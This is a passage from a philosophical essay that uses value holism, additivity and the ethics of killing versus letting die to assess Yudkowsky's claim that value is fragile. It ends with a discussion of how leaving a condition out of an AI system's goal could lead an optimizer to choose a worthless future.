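Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, goes further and argues that for some kinds of parts, additivity puts no limit on the values of wholes. These parts are propositions. A proposition is part of any other proposition that implies it, so "the ball is red" is part of "the ball is scarlet". A whole is a proposition specific enough to settle everything that matters to value.

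Suppose there are only three possible futures: the best one, worth 100, the endless replay, worth 1, and extinction, worth 0. The smallest parts are the propositions that rule out just one future. The best future has two of them, "not the replay" and "not extinction". Brown's method works backwards from the values of the futures to the values of these parts:

- "not the best future" is worth −49.5
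- "not the replay" is worth 49.5
- "not extinction" is worth 50.5

The best future is then worth 49.5 + 50.5 = 100, the replay −49.5 + 50.5 = 1, and extinction −49.5 + 49.5 = 0. Brown proves that a solution like this exists for any values and any finite number of wholes, so a very fragile set of values can be additive in Brown's sense. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which was about a fixed list of dimensions.

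We might feel that working backwards is cheating, because the values of the parts ought to explain the value of the whole. Brown replies that he isn't discussing that stronger view, which he finds very implausible. Schwarz raises a different objection in *On Brown on the composition of value*. Suppose all three futures are worth 10. Brown's method then makes each of the smallest parts worth 5, including "not the third future". But that proposition just means that either the first or the second future comes about. Since both are worth 10, it seems that the proposition should be worth 10 too.

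Brown thinks that additivity does matter when the parts are complete, meaning that they could exist on their own. Nothing can be red without being some particular shade of red, so redness is incomplete. A quarter of a painting is complete, since the painter could cut it out and hang it by itself. If a painting is good because its two halves contrast, its value may well exceed the sum of theirs, since neither half has that contrast alone. By this standard, a level of novelty is incomplete, because any future that has it must also have some level of pleasure, but a century is complete, because history could have consisted of that century alone. So even for Brown, it is a substantive question whether the value of a future is the sum of the values of its centuries, and the question becomes important if variety across a life or a history matters.

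Brown also discusses a stricter kind of additivity, which he takes from the philosopher Graham Oddie. It requires the parts to be independent features, so that every combination of them is possible, and it does rule out some values. Suppose that, as with the product, a future is good only if it has both pleasure and novelty, and the other three combinations are equally worthless. Pleasure then makes a difference only when novelty is present, whereas in a sum of the two features it would make the same difference either way.

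Oddie's requirement seems arbitrary to Brown. If there were exactly five complete futures, for instance, no set of independent features could generate them, because five is a prime number. Schwarz disagrees with the underlying idea that we can rely only on our judgements about complete worlds, since people also weigh particular pros and cons. Schwarz's view suits the debate about fragility better on this point, because that debate starts from a list of things such as pleasure and novelty, and it makes sense to ask whether their contributions add up.

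### Can fragility decide between Moore and Dancy?

Hurka's result supports a short argument that fragility can't be evidence for Moore's account over Dancy's, or the reverse. Fragility is a claim about overall value, and both accounts can assign the same overall value to every future. If they do, they also assign the same loss to any omission.

The argument seems right, but two accounts can agree on the size of a loss and still explain it differently. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, thinks that in some cases it doesn't matter which explanation we choose. For example, John Stuart Mill held that reading poetry has value only if the reader enjoys it. We can say either that the enjoyment makes the reading valuable or that the value belongs to the combination of the two, and the difference between these claims seems insignificant.

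In other cases one explanation fits much better. Some people think it is good when a vicious person suffers. If the vice made the pain simply good, the right response would be simple pleasure. Hurka thinks the best response is more sombre, because the pain is still bad as pain even though justice is being done. This fits Moore's account. Dancy's account fits Derek Parfit's example better. In it, someone works to preserve Venice, and the city survives after their death because of those efforts. If this makes anything better, it seems to be the person's life and work. It would be odd to place the extra value in a whole consisting of the work, the later city and the causal link between them.

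We can ask the same about the endless replay. If its pleasure is still good, we should feel some gladness about the pleasure and dismay at everything missing. If the pleasure has lost its value, there is nothing to be glad about. Someone's reaction to the replay might therefore be evidence for one account, but the size of the loss would not be.

Dancy's account also raises a question that Moore's doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* illustrates it with someone who enjoys another person's pain. Why should the pleasure become bad, rather than the pain becoming even worse? In the replay of Model C, a follower of Dancy has to decide whether pleasure and contact with reality have both dropped to 0, or whether contact with reality has kept its 3.87 and pleasure has fallen to −3.87. The total is 0 either way. Moore can avoid this choice by assigning the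 loss to the whole.

General arguments about simplicity don't settle the matter. In *Two Kinds of Holism about Values*, Brown objects that Dancy's account gives one thing many values, when we need only the value it has by itself. Fletcher replies that Moore's account needs just as many values, because it replaces one pleasure that has three values with three wholes that have one value each. Arguments from reasons don't settle it either. In *Are there organic unities?* (2003), Dancy argues for his account from an essential link between values and reasons, but Brown argues that Moore's account is the one that preserves such a link.

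The difference in explanation may matter most when someone has judged only a few futures and has to extend those judgements to new ones. Suppose a person is sure that the replay in Model C is worth 0, then considers a universe with 60 units of resources instead of 30. The optimizer would put 30 units into pleasure and 30 into contact with reality. If neither has any value without novelty, the larger replay is worth 0 too. But if both keep their value and the whole has a fixed disvalue of 7.75, the larger replay is worth 10.95 − 7.75 = 3.2, or about 24% of the value of the best future possible with 60 units.

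A follower of Moore can restore the agreement by letting the disvalue of the whole grow exactly as fast as the value of its parts. Hurka discusses a similar move using the view, which some people may hold, that the existence of whooping cranes has value but no number of them could make up for the absence of humanity. Moore's account can fit this view only if every crane adds the same value while the group as a whole has a disvalue that grows at just the right rate to keep the total below a limit. Hurka calls this "hopelessly artificial" compared with saying that each further crane is worth less. If bliss without novelty would be worthless however much of it there was, Dancy's explanation of that case is likewise less artificial than Moore's.

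## What the boredom example shows

An endless replay of one blissful experience could be worthless for at least three reasons, and only the second involves a feature that stops counting. The bliss may still be good, but repetition may be a separate evil large enough to cancel it, as in Model B. Novelty may be an enabler, so that bliss counts for nothing once it is no longer new, as in Model C. Or each replay may be as good as the first while the pattern they form is bad, as a follower of Moore would say. Yudkowsky doesn't choose between these explanations, but we can compare them because they lead to different predictions about slightly altered replays.

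### Variety across a life

Philosophers of wellbeing have discussed the pattern explanation on a smaller scale. Heathwood (2013) asks in *Organic Unities* how the value of a whole life relates to the value of its days. The simplest answer is that the life's value is the sum of the days' values. Suppose two people each live 30,000 days, and every day of both lives is worth 10 points. One person's days are suitably varied, while the other does exactly the same thing every day. Both lives add up to 300,000 points, but Roderick Chisholm and Noah Lemos, whom Heathwood cites, hold that the varied life is better. If they are right, its extra value can't come from any single day.

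Critics such as Fred Feldman reply that variety may be good only because it prevents boredom. People who judge the uniform life to be worse may be picturing a bored person, even though all the days in the example are equally good. This reply is an even bigger problem for Yudkowsky's example than for Chisholm's. The mind that replays its favourite experience doesn't get bored, so if monotony is bad only because it causes boredom, nothing is wrong with the replay.

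Even if Chisholm is right, his judgement is much weaker than the fragility thesis. Someone can prefer the varied life and still think that 30,000 good days, all alike, make a rather good life. The pattern explanation also has to show why the pattern would be bad enough to cancel nearly all the value of the replays.

### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose we add pleasure to the replay and change nothing else. In Model B, raising pleasure from 15 units to 20 lifts the value of the future from −0.25 to about 0.35, which is better than extinction. In Model C, the value stays at 0 however much pleasure we add. The pattern explanation can give either result, as it did for the universe with 60 units of resources.

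Readers can test this by comparing an endless replay of a warm bath with an endless replay of the greatest joy anyone has felt. If the joyful loop is even slightly better, the strict enabler explanation is false.

The enabler explanation has more trouble when the pleasure is replaced with pain. Hardly anyone thinks that torture becomes harmless by the millionth repetition. But if nothing counts without novelty, an endless replay of agony is no worse than an endless replay of bliss. Defenders of the enabler explanation therefore have to say that only good things need novelty to count. That may be true, but it needs its own defence. On the other two explanations, each replay has the same value as the first experience, so they correctly imply that the loop of agony is terrible.

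Suppose the experience is worth 10 points when it is new. If novelty is strictly an enabler, the second run is worth nothing, which seems too harsh, since people can enjoy a favourite film twice. On a softer version, each run is worth half as much as the one before. The second is then worth 5 points and the tenth about 0.02, and the total never exceeds 20, however many times the experience is replayed. A million new experiences of the same quality would be worth 10 million points.

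This halving version makes the future about as fragile as Yudkowsky's thesis requires. But the pleasure of every run still counts in favour of it, if only slightly. Familiarity attenuates this reason without disabling it, so the polarity of pleasure never changes. Someone can therefore keep most of what is attractive in the enabler explanation and still be an atomist by Dancy's definition.

The separate-bad explanation has a different difficulty with long replays. A single fixed penalty would soon be tiny beside the accumulated pleasure, so the penalty has to grow with the number of repeats, at nearly the same rate as the pleasure. If each repeat loses 8 points, a million runs are worth about 2 million points, a fifth of what a million new experiences would be worth. If each repeat loses 12 points, the total is about −2 million, and extinction would be far better. The future is merely pointless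 only if the penalty per repeat is very close to 10. Model B ended up near zero because its penalty of 8 happens to be close to the 7.75 points that it cancels. *Value is Fragile* describes futures that have lost human values as dull, and as "Something whose loss you wouldn't mourn". That description seems to fit zero better than a large negative number, and the halving version produces that result without a coincidence.

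On the pattern explanation, every run is worth 10 points, and no particular run accounts for the lost value. Two runs hardly make a pattern and a million do, so followers of this explanation can agree with the halving version that the second run adds a lot to the whole and the millionth almost nothing. The two explanations differ when the runs happen at the same time. The mind in Yudkowsky's example fills all the space it can ever reach with the same experience, so presumably many copies run at once in distant places. None of them comes first, so the halving version, which counts a new experience in full and its repeats for less, needs some way to pick out the new one. The pattern explanation doesn't, because a million identical copies form the same monotonous pattern side by side as in sequence.

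Finally, suppose that the beings remember nothing between replays, so every run feels new to them. The enabler explanation then implies that the replay regains its full value if novelty means feeling new, but not if it means being new in the history of the universe. Yudkowsky seems to have the historical meaning in mind. In his example of feelings without real objects, a mind feels that it is having incredibly novel experiences, but he still calls its future repetitive because the feeling is false. On the other two explanations, repetition is bad whether or not anyone remembers it. If a reader finds the replay much better once nobody remembers it, that supports Feldman's suspicion that people were picturing boredom.

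Forgetting also makes it unclear whether the replay is one life. If nothing carries over from one run to the next, the future may contain a vast number of short, identical lives, none of them monotonous in itself. Chisholm's judgement about variety within a life would then not count against this future, and the pattern explanation would need a separate claim about variety across a population or a history.

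| Change to the replay | Repetition is a separate bad | Novelty is an enabler | The pattern is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pleasure in every run | Better | No change (slightly better on the halving version) | Better, unless the pattern's badness grows equally fast |
| Agony in place of pleasure | Much worse | No change, unless only good things need novelty | Much worse |
| The second run compared with the millionth | Equally costly, if every repeat costs the same | Both worth nothing (the second worth far more on the halving version) | Equally good in themselves, but the second hardly makes a pattern |
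| No memory of earlier runs | No change | Full value returns if novelty means feeling new | No change |

The separate-bad and pattern explanations make the same predictions about pain and memory, and can make the same ones about pleasure, so the tests do little to distinguish them. The tests are better at distinguishing both from the strict enabler explanation, the only one of the three that requires pleasure to lose its polarity. Its predictions about pleasure and pain are hard to believe. The halving version probably fits most people's reactions best, although it must also be limited to good things in the same way, and it is still unclear what it implies about simultaneous copies.

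A defender of simple addition could also adopt a proposal by Michael Zimmerman, which Heathwood describes. On this proposal, the bare state of being pleased is too thinly described to have any value, and only a fuller state, such as being pleased about a particular fact, has value. In the replay case, the valuable item would be "delight in something new", while "delight in the same thing again" would be a different item with little value of its own. This gives the right sum, but only by the same move as replacing "pleasure" with "innocent pleasure".

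### Breathing, chess and aliens

Yudkowsky exempts two kinds of repetitive activity from boredom. The first is very low-level activity, such as breathing or cell division, that nobody could avoid repeating and that supports more interesting things. The second is very high-level activity, such as thinking, that people identify with or value, and that stays the same in outline but leaves room for an immense range of particular cases. For example, someone who is uncovering the laws of physics shouldn't get tired of changing their beliefs in response to evidence. Yudkowsky thinks people should look for novelty at the levels in between, which include games, books and conversations.

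The same activity can seem new at one level and repetitive at another. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game because each opponent and position is different. Then it gains access to its own code and sees that it has used the same procedure to evaluate positions every time. The games haven't changed, but the program might now regard them all as repeats.

A holist could cite the boredom example as evidence. Repetition counts against playing the same level of a video game forever but not against breathing, so its role depends on context. An atomist would answer that the relevant feature was always the repetition of mid-level activities. This answer is better here than in many other cases because Yudkowsky describes the value as a steady stream of mid-level novelty from the start, rather than adding the restriction to avoid a counterexample. The holist and the atomist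 are then disagreeing about what to call the feature, and replaying the level forever is bad whichever name they use.

Yudkowsky also suggests that there can be too much novelty. If aliens became bored more easily than humans do, they might look at one day of one human life and never bother with the rest. Their civilization would seem needlessly chaotic to humans, since nobody would play a game long enough to get good at it. So more novelty would improve a dull future but might spoil a frantic one. An atomist can say that the extra novelty in the frantic future is still good but is outweighed by the lost skill, while a holist can say that it is no longer good. Fragility doesn't depend on which of them is right, because an optimizer without boredom would produce a dull future, not a frantic one.

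### Illusions and unconscious discoveries

Yudkowsky's other two examples don't both favour the same explanation. In one, a mind feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but has done neither. If illusion is a separate bad, making the false joy more intense makes this future better. If contact with reality is an enabler, without which the joy doesn't count, the extra intensity adds nothing. Comparing early and late cases is less informative here than it was for the replay, since the first imaginary friend is as imaginary as the millionth. The enabler explanation therefore implies that even a single illusion of this kind is worth nothing, which may be hard to accept of a happy dream. The illusions in the example are also repetitive, so some of the loss may come from the repetition.

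The other example is an agent that makes real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. Here the separate-bad explanation looks weak. A barren planet has no consciousness either, and few people regard that as an evil large enough to cancel the good of a whole civilization. It seems more natural to say that discoveries need somebody to appreciate them. Moore's own leading example of a whole that is worth more than its parts, as Heathwood presents it, fits almost as well. Moore thought that unseen beauty and bare consciousness each have little value, but that consciousness of beauty has a great deal. On this account, the unconscious future lacks the combination that would have made it valuable, rather than containing something bad that spoils it.

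More discoveries would add nothing to this future if consciousness is an enabler, and very little on Moore's account, so the pleasure test barely distinguishes the two views. The memory test doesn't apply, because there is nobody to remember or forget. Yudkowsky isn't sure the case is possible, and says consciousness still confuses him to some extent.

### From one imagined future to all of them

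In each of these examples, the reader imagines taking one thing away from a good future and sees how little of its value is left. Philosophers have argued about this method in the ethics of killing. Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, describes two men who will each inherit a fortune if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns the child in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones sneaks in with the same plan, but sees the child slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. Jones stands ready to push the child's head back under, but does not need to, and watches him drown.

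Rachels designed the cases to be exactly alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die. He thinks neither man behaved better than the other, and concludes that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter morally in itself. On his view, a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is therefore in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for the same reasons.

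The philosopher Shelly Kagan accepts, for the sake of argument, that Smith and Jones are equally bad, but attacks the step from this pair to all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that this step requires any factor that matters at all to make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan thinks this assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from its features. He asks why the contributions should be added rather than multiplied or combined in some other way. If they are multiplied, doubling one changes nothing whenever another is zero, so we can infer little about other pairs from a pair with no visible difference.

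Kagan's other objection is that somebody might find an equally good pair in which killing does seem far worse. The method would then prove that killing both is and isn't worse than letting die. Scott Hill has proposed a rival case of roughly this kind, in which a man finds his cousin already drowning and chooses to kill him when he could have let him die. Hill judges this to be worse than what either Smith or Jones did. He argues in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology* that at least one of the conflicting intuitions must be mistaken, so each side has to explain the other's mistake. Kagan's criticism suggests instead that people may be right about each case and wrong only to generalize from it.

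Brown gives an example, based on Kant, in which generalizing from one pair fails. Suppose a virtuous person's life is worth 10 if they are happy and 4 if they aren't, and a vicious person's is worth −6 if they are happy and −2 if they aren't. Happiness adds 6 points in the first pair and subtracts 4 in the second. Anyone who studied only virtuous people would wrongly conclude that happiness makes vicious people's lives better too. Brown argues that additivity, properly stated, is compatible with this view, and that Kagan has discredited only a naive version of it. But believing that value is additive in Brown's sense doesn't justify generalizing from one pair to all pairs.

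Rachels finds no difference in one pair of cases and infers that there is none anywhere, whereas Yudkowsky finds an enormous difference between a good human future and the endless replay, and treats it as evidence of what happens whenever a future lacks novelty. Both inferences hold only if the feature being compared plays the same role in other cases.

The boredom example also has trouble meeting Rachels's own standard that the two cases differ in only one respect. A friendship on a loop never deepens, and finding the same fact again isn't a discovery. Removing novelty therefore removes growth and learning too, and their absence may explain some of the loss. If the mind still valued real discoveries, it would have a reason to stop replaying old ones. It lacks that reason only if it counts every repeat as a new discovery, and then the error in its goal concerns discovery as well as novelty.

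A holist would object even to a perfectly matched pair. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy allows that a simpler case can show how a feature might very well count in a harder one, but not how it must. By this standard, the replay shows that a lack of novelty can ruin a future, but not that it always does. A community that spends eternity absorbed in contemplation might have very little novelty, and some religious traditions have imagined the best possible future roughly that way.

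### Does novelty count by default?

Holists need some way to learn from experience, or they could never say in advance that anything matters. Mark Lance and Margaret Little, who are holists themselves, illustrate the worry with shoelace colour. If any feature can count for an action, against it or not at all, inflicting pain seems to have no closer connection to wrongness than shoelace colour has. For the far future, the worry is that nobody could say beforehand whether leaving novelty out of an AI's goal would be any worse than leaving out shoelace colour.

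Dancy answers that some reasons, called default reasons, "arrive switched on", although circumstances can switch them off, while others need something to switch them on. Default reasons seem to be just what Yudkowsky needs. If novelty is one, it counts in favour of a future unless something interferes, so anyone who thinks a future without it would be fine has to say what has interfered.

McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that the distinction between default reasons, which need no enabler, and other reasons fails if it is supposed to be a deep fact about the reasons themselves. Suppose that pain counts against an action unless it is part of an athletic achievement or a deserved punishment. The fact that a certain pain is neither of these helps to explain why it counts against the action, so that fact is an enabler, even though pain seemed to need none. The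 only reasons that need no enabler are therefore the ones that nothing can switch off. (McKeever and Ridge set aside conditions that every reason shares, such as the agent's being able to perform the action.) If they are right, a holist who calls novelty a default reason in this deep sense has conceded the atomist's claim that novelty always counts the same way.

Lance and Little offer a version based on understanding. In the board game Diplomacy, players agree to allow deception, so a lie might not count against a move. We can understand this exception only if we already know how lying counts in ordinary life. Similarly, perhaps we understand why repetition is harmless in breathing only by contrast with cases where it is dreary. McKeever and Ridge reply that something similar holds for any reason that can fail to count, since nobody can understand why it doesn't count in one case without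 some idea of how it counts in others, so this version doesn't distinguish pain from shoelace colour.

They are more sympathetic to a practical reading of default reasons, but they suggest that such a default may justify confidence only about the moral landscape people actually live in. This is a serious limit for fragility, because people learned that variety matters from human lives, with human memories and lifespans of about eighty years. The future Yudkowsky describes is very far from those conditions. The default gives some reason to expect that novelty will still matter there, but it is weakest in the case where Yudkowsky's argument relies on it.

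### Only the futures an optimizer would choose

A better reply to the holist is that the fragility claim concerns only the futures that an optimizer with the incomplete goal would choose, not every future without novelty. The contemplatives and chess players matter only if the optimizer would produce them. If the replay is the highest-scoring outcome and is nearly worthless, then value is fragile to the omission of novelty from the goal, even if many other futures without novelty would be very good.

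One objection is that any capable agent would seek novelty as a means to its other goals. Solving new mathematical problems, inventing technology and preparing for unfamiliar situations all help with almost any goal, and boredom presumably evolved because it was useful. Yudkowsky's answer, as above, is that an agent with no taste for novelty would search less as it found less that was useful. Human boredom isn't the most efficient way to balance exploring against using the best method found so far, and people now want novelty for its own sake, beyond what such a search requires. This answer seems right about the very long run, but it doesn't settle how long the exploration would last, and a search lasting millions of years might contain more of interest than human history has so far. Its value would depend partly on whether anyone was conscious during it, and even then could be a tiny fraction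 of what the universe might have contained.

A harder question is what the optimizer would repeat. Yudkowsky says a single highly optimized experience, which suggests something like a moment of bliss. But the mind has almost every other human value, and many things people value take time. Raising a child or mastering an instrument takes years, and a friendship needs more than a few seconds. By this mind's own standards, the best unit to repeat might be a whole life or the thousand-year history of a city. Each run would then contain plenty of novelty for the people in it, and it is much less obvious that a universe full of such runs would be worth almost nothing. Restricting the claim to reachable futures makes it easier to defend against holists, but also makes it depend on a prediction about the optimizer that the example doesn't establish.

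### Strange futures that inherit human standards

Yudkowsky has a further answer to the charge of parochialism. *Value is Fragile* describes a galactic civilization full of strange beings, with pleasures and goals that no human could understand, as what happens if things go right. People can abandon old values, but when they do so for the better, they are following a higher standard that is itself part of human psychology. Yudkowsky fears a future that drifts away from human values without such a standard to guide it.

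So Yudkowsky doesn't have to hold that novelty must matter forever. If our descendants stopped valuing it for reasons that were good by human standards of improvement, the result might be a good future. This answers much of the holist's complaint, since it allows the role of novelty to change with circumstances.

The boredom example also raises the question of whether two universes with identical endless replays could differ in value. Suppose that in one, thoughtful descendants of humanity chose the replay after long reflection, and in the other, a mind without boredom imposed it. If the first is better because of how it came about, then a suitable history is an enabler, and Yudkowsky's view is more holist than it looked. If they are equally valuable, the history matters only as evidence, because a civilization that keeps human standards is more likely to end up somewhere good. The essay's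 phrase "reliable inheritance" fits the second reading better. On that reading, Yudkowsky can say that thoughtful descendants would be very unlikely to choose the replay, and that it would be no better if they did.

The allowance can also make the claim untestable, because if someone describes an attractive future without novelty, a defender can always say that it must have inherited human standards in some way. To keep the claim testable, we have to fix the contents of the goal in advance and ask what an optimizer would do with exactly that goal.

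### How stable the role of novelty has to be

Fragility does require some stability in how a lack of novelty affects value. A lack of novelty must remove most of the value throughout the range of futures the optimizer might plausibly pick. If it ruined one replay but did no harm in very similar ones, the outcome would depend on which replay the optimizer happened to choose.

Atomism about novelty is in one respect a much broader claim than fragility, since a single possible future in which novelty counts for nothing would refute it. Finding such a future, among contemplatives or easily bored aliens, would not affect fragility. In another respect atomism is too weak to support fragility, as in Model A, where the loss is only 18%. Fragility requires a large effect over a narrow range, and constant polarity establishes neither.

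The exceptions can still matter, because an optimizer doesn't choose at random. Suppose that among 10,000 possible replays, a lack of novelty is ruinous in all but ten. A random choice would have a one in a thousand chance of a good outcome. But the optimizer picks the replay with the highest score, and the ten exceptions may share a feature that raises their scores. If they are the ones that repeat a whole civilization rather than a moment of bliss, an optimizer that values friendship, achievement and knowledge could pick one of them.

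## Missing features and missing conditions in an AI's goal

Suppose an engineer has to check a goal before a powerful AI system starts to optimize it. If value is a plain sum, the engineer can check the features one by one, because the goal can be wrong only by leaving out something that matters or giving something the wrong weight. If holism is true, a goal can include everything that matters, weigh it all correctly in familiar circumstances, and still fail because a feature stops counting when some condition no longer holds.

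### A goal that includes everything

Take only pleasure (*P*) and novelty (*N*), with 30 units of resources to divide between them. A unit of novelty is always worth 1 point. A unit of pleasure is worth 2 points if the future has at least 5 units of novelty, and nothing otherwise:

value = 2*P* + *N* if *N* is at least 5, and otherwise *N*

In the engineer's goal, a future's score is 2*P* + *N*. The goal includes both features, counts both in the right direction, and matches the true value exactly in every future with at least 5 units of novelty.

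| Pleasure | Novelty | Score under the goal | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 55 | 55 |
| 26 | 4 | 56 | 4 |
| 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The first row is the best attainable future, but the optimizer chooses the last, which is worth nothing. To repair the goal, the engineer has to add the condition that pleasure counts only when *N* is at least 5, but doesn't need to add another feature or change any weights.

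Leaving a condition out of an AI's goal does harm only if the optimizer gains by violating it. In Model C, nothing counts without 5 units of novelty, but an optimizer that maximized only the sum of the three square roots would still choose the even split, which happens to meet the condition.

An atomist can say that the real feature was always "pleasure in a future with enough novelty", so the goal was missing a feature. The repair is the same on either description, but the holist's is probably more useful to the engineer, because someone who sees both pleasure and novelty on a list of features has little reason to suspect a problem.

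The engineer could also keep the goal additive and subtract 60 points whenever novelty is below 5. The last row would then score 0, and the optimizer would choose the best future. So an additive goal can lead to the right choice even when value isn't additive. The patched goal would still be inaccurate, since it scores a future with 4 units of novelty and no pleasure at −56 when that future is worth 4. An AI system that had to take risks might accept terrible gambles to avoid that future.

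### How many numbers a goal needs

Suppose 20 features matter, and each is either present or absent in a future. The length of a full specification depends on how the features combine.

| How features combine | What the goal must specify | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Value is additive | A starting value and one weight per feature | 21 |
| Any two features can interact | The same, plus one number for each of 190 pairs | 211 |
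| Every combination may differ | One value for each of 2<sup>20</sup> combinations | 1,048,576 |

Constant polarity doesn't imply additivity, so the first row doesn't fit every atomist. An atomist in Dancy's sense could hold that each of the 20 features improves every future it is added to, by an amount that depends on all the others. That view may need the full table. The last row doesn't fit every holist either. A holist might think that each feature has exactly one disabler and that the features otherwise add up, which takes 21 numbers and a list of 20 disablers. In the example of pleasure and novelty, the condition adds a single number, the threshold of 5.

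The count measures complexity, and complexity alone doesn't make value fragile. If all 1,048,576 values lay between 90 and 100, with extinction at 0, an optimizer with a hopelessly wrong goal would still keep at least 90% of the best value. (The information bound that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy proved also concerns the length of a goal, but it needs further assumptions to get from length to catastrophe.)

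The number of combinations matters more for testing. If value is additive and the 20 features can occur separately, 21 judgements are enough to determine the value of every combination: one about a future with none of the features and one about each feature on its own. If the features may interact differently in every combination, any untested combination could have an unexpected value. An engineer who judged one combination a minute, day and night, would need about two years to get through all of the roughly one million combinations.

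### Whether anyone can write the conditions down

McKeever and Ridge's example of Kant on happiness shows that a principle can specify when a feature counts. Väyrynen's *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* gives a simpler example, the principle that pleasure counts in favour of an action except when it is a sadist's pleasure in a victim's pain.

An engineer also needs the list of exceptions to be finite. One approach Väyrynen describes is to list them all. For example, a promise gives a reason to act provided that it was informed and uncoerced, that it requires nothing impermissible, that the other person hasn't cancelled it, and so on. Some philosophers argue that "and so on" must stand for a finite list, because people know right from wrong in particular cases, and they couldn't if they had to check for endlessly many possible disablers. Väyrynen thinks this needs more support, since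 it isn't obvious why human limits should restrict how complex morality is. The argument is weaker still when applied to an optimizer's goal. At most it shows that the list is finite for the cases people can judge, and a strong optimizer may create cases unlike any of those.

Another approach is to look for whatever explains both the rule and its exceptions. Perhaps inequality is bad because it is unfair. Inequality that results from people's own choices may not be unfair, and so may not be bad. If so, a goal that counts unfairness as bad doesn't need a list of harmless inequalities.

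*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives a small working example of a robot learning when a feature matters. A kitchen robot should keep its distance from a hot stove but can ignore that distance when the stove is cold. The robot learns this from a person who compares two situations and says in which one it better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. If the stove is off in both, the person says they are equal, and the robot learns that distance doesn't matter in that case. In simulations, this method needed a tenth as many questions about overall preferences as the methods it was compared with. Twelve people also taught the system their own preferences in person.

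A holist would say that the stove's being cold disables the reason to keep away from it. But Forsey-Smerek and colleagues describe the user's preference for safety as constant, and an atomist would say that safety was always the real reason. The robot behaves the same way on both accounts. Someone has to name distance from the stove as a feature, but nobody has to tell the robot that heat is the relevant condition.

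Other attempts to formalize context have been more limited or less successful. *Accounting for Context* (2026) is about an AI system that is unsure which ethical theory is right. The system multiplies its confidence in each theory's assessment of each action by a number that depends on the circumstances and is greater than 0 and no greater than 1. This can weaken a theory's influence on a decision but can't remove or reverse it, so the circumstances work as attenuators and not as disablers.

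Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, tried to infer from people's judgements the conditions that affect how they judge an action. They had 101 participants respond to 300 scenarios, covering six kinds of action such as lying for one's own benefit and killing to protect someone. Participants could blame the action, support it or stay neutral. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night, and 59% of the responses were supportive. A program grouped scenarios in which people judged the same action similarly, then looked for conditions that distinguished the groups. Its predictions matched the majority response about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models asked directly and about 33% for random guessing. The conditions it found therefore had some predictive value, but they missed many of the majority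 responses.

Designers can also give an AI system only abstract values and let it work out what they require in each case. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) based a test on this idea, in which a value such as loyalty yields different precepts in different situations. They found persistent weaknesses in the reasoning of the language models they tested.

Dancy replies that such principles would be cosmic accidents. Their defenders say that this depends on what goodness is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives McKeever and Ridge's example of a view on which being good is the same thing as being non-malicious pleasure. On that view, the principle that pleasure is good unless it is malicious would be no more accidental than the nature of goodness itself.

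An optimizer could do perfectly well without a principle if it had a table giving the correct value of every possible future. Both sides agree that such a table wouldn't count as a principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. But nobody can fill in the table for futures that nobody has thought about. The engineer has to generalize from known cases, and a pattern that holds among them by accident gives no reason to expect that it will hold in new ones. If Dancy is right, a correct goal may exist, but people would have little reason to trust any goal in cases very different from those they had checked.

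People can often get by with a rule that fails in strange circumstances. Väyrynen points out that "killing is wrong" can be a reliable guide in the actual world even if most killings would be permissible self-defence in a violent world like that of the *Mad Max* films. Most people will never live in such a world, but a powerful optimizer might create one if it ranked highly under the optimizer's goal.

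### Learned goals and the missing nose

Modern AI systems learn much of their behaviour from examples, which may make the omissions Yudkowsky describes unlikely. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares forgetting boredom to a child forgetting the nose when drawing a face from memory. Grace looked at portraits generated by a system trained on photographs and found that almost none had anything obviously wrong with them, and none lacked a nose. Learned values might likewise be slightly inaccurate in many places without missing a whole component. Yudkowsky's examples set one component to zero, so they provide little evidence about small errors spread across many components.

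Grace adds that people's values differ, perhaps even after long reflection. If an AI's values fell within the human range, its control of the future might be no worse for you than control by other people. Training on more data should also bring its values closer to human ones. Grace can't think of any concrete values that are close enough to human ones for training to produce them but would still be an absolute disaster.

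There is some evidence that language models miss morally relevant features. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether models could identify the relevant features of unfamiliar cases and whether they could weigh them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat were worse than people without philosophical training at identifying the features, and Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing them. All three models are now old, and a poor answer about a case is different from a permanent gap in a system's goal. Still, the result suggests that learning about morality may be harder than learning that faces have noses.

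The main answer to Grace is again extremal Goodhart. A portrait website produces typical faces, not the highest-scoring ones. A network that recognizes ordinary faces very well may give its highest score to an image that no human would call a face. Similarly, a model could rate ordinary lives accurately and still give its highest score to a terrible future.

The goal 2*P* + *N* is a simple example of what Grace couldn't think of. Suppose every human life so far has contained at least 5 units of novelty. A system trained on a billion of these lives could learn 2*P* + *N* and fit all of them perfectly. More lives of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error, because the goal is correct on those lives. Whether this goal is close to human values depends, as in the dispute between Turner and Wentworth, on how we measure distance. The goal lacks a condition rather than a feature, so someone who gives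 this answer can accept much of what Grace says about noses.

A defender of Grace can reply that AI systems needn't search for the highest score. A planner could favour plans that resemble ones people have made before, much as an image generator stays close to the pictures it learned from. That would probably avoid the endless replay, but it might also rule out many excellent futures, since a very good distant future could look as strange to us as our world would to a medieval peasant. It also wouldn't show that value is robust, because the fragility claim is about strong optimization.

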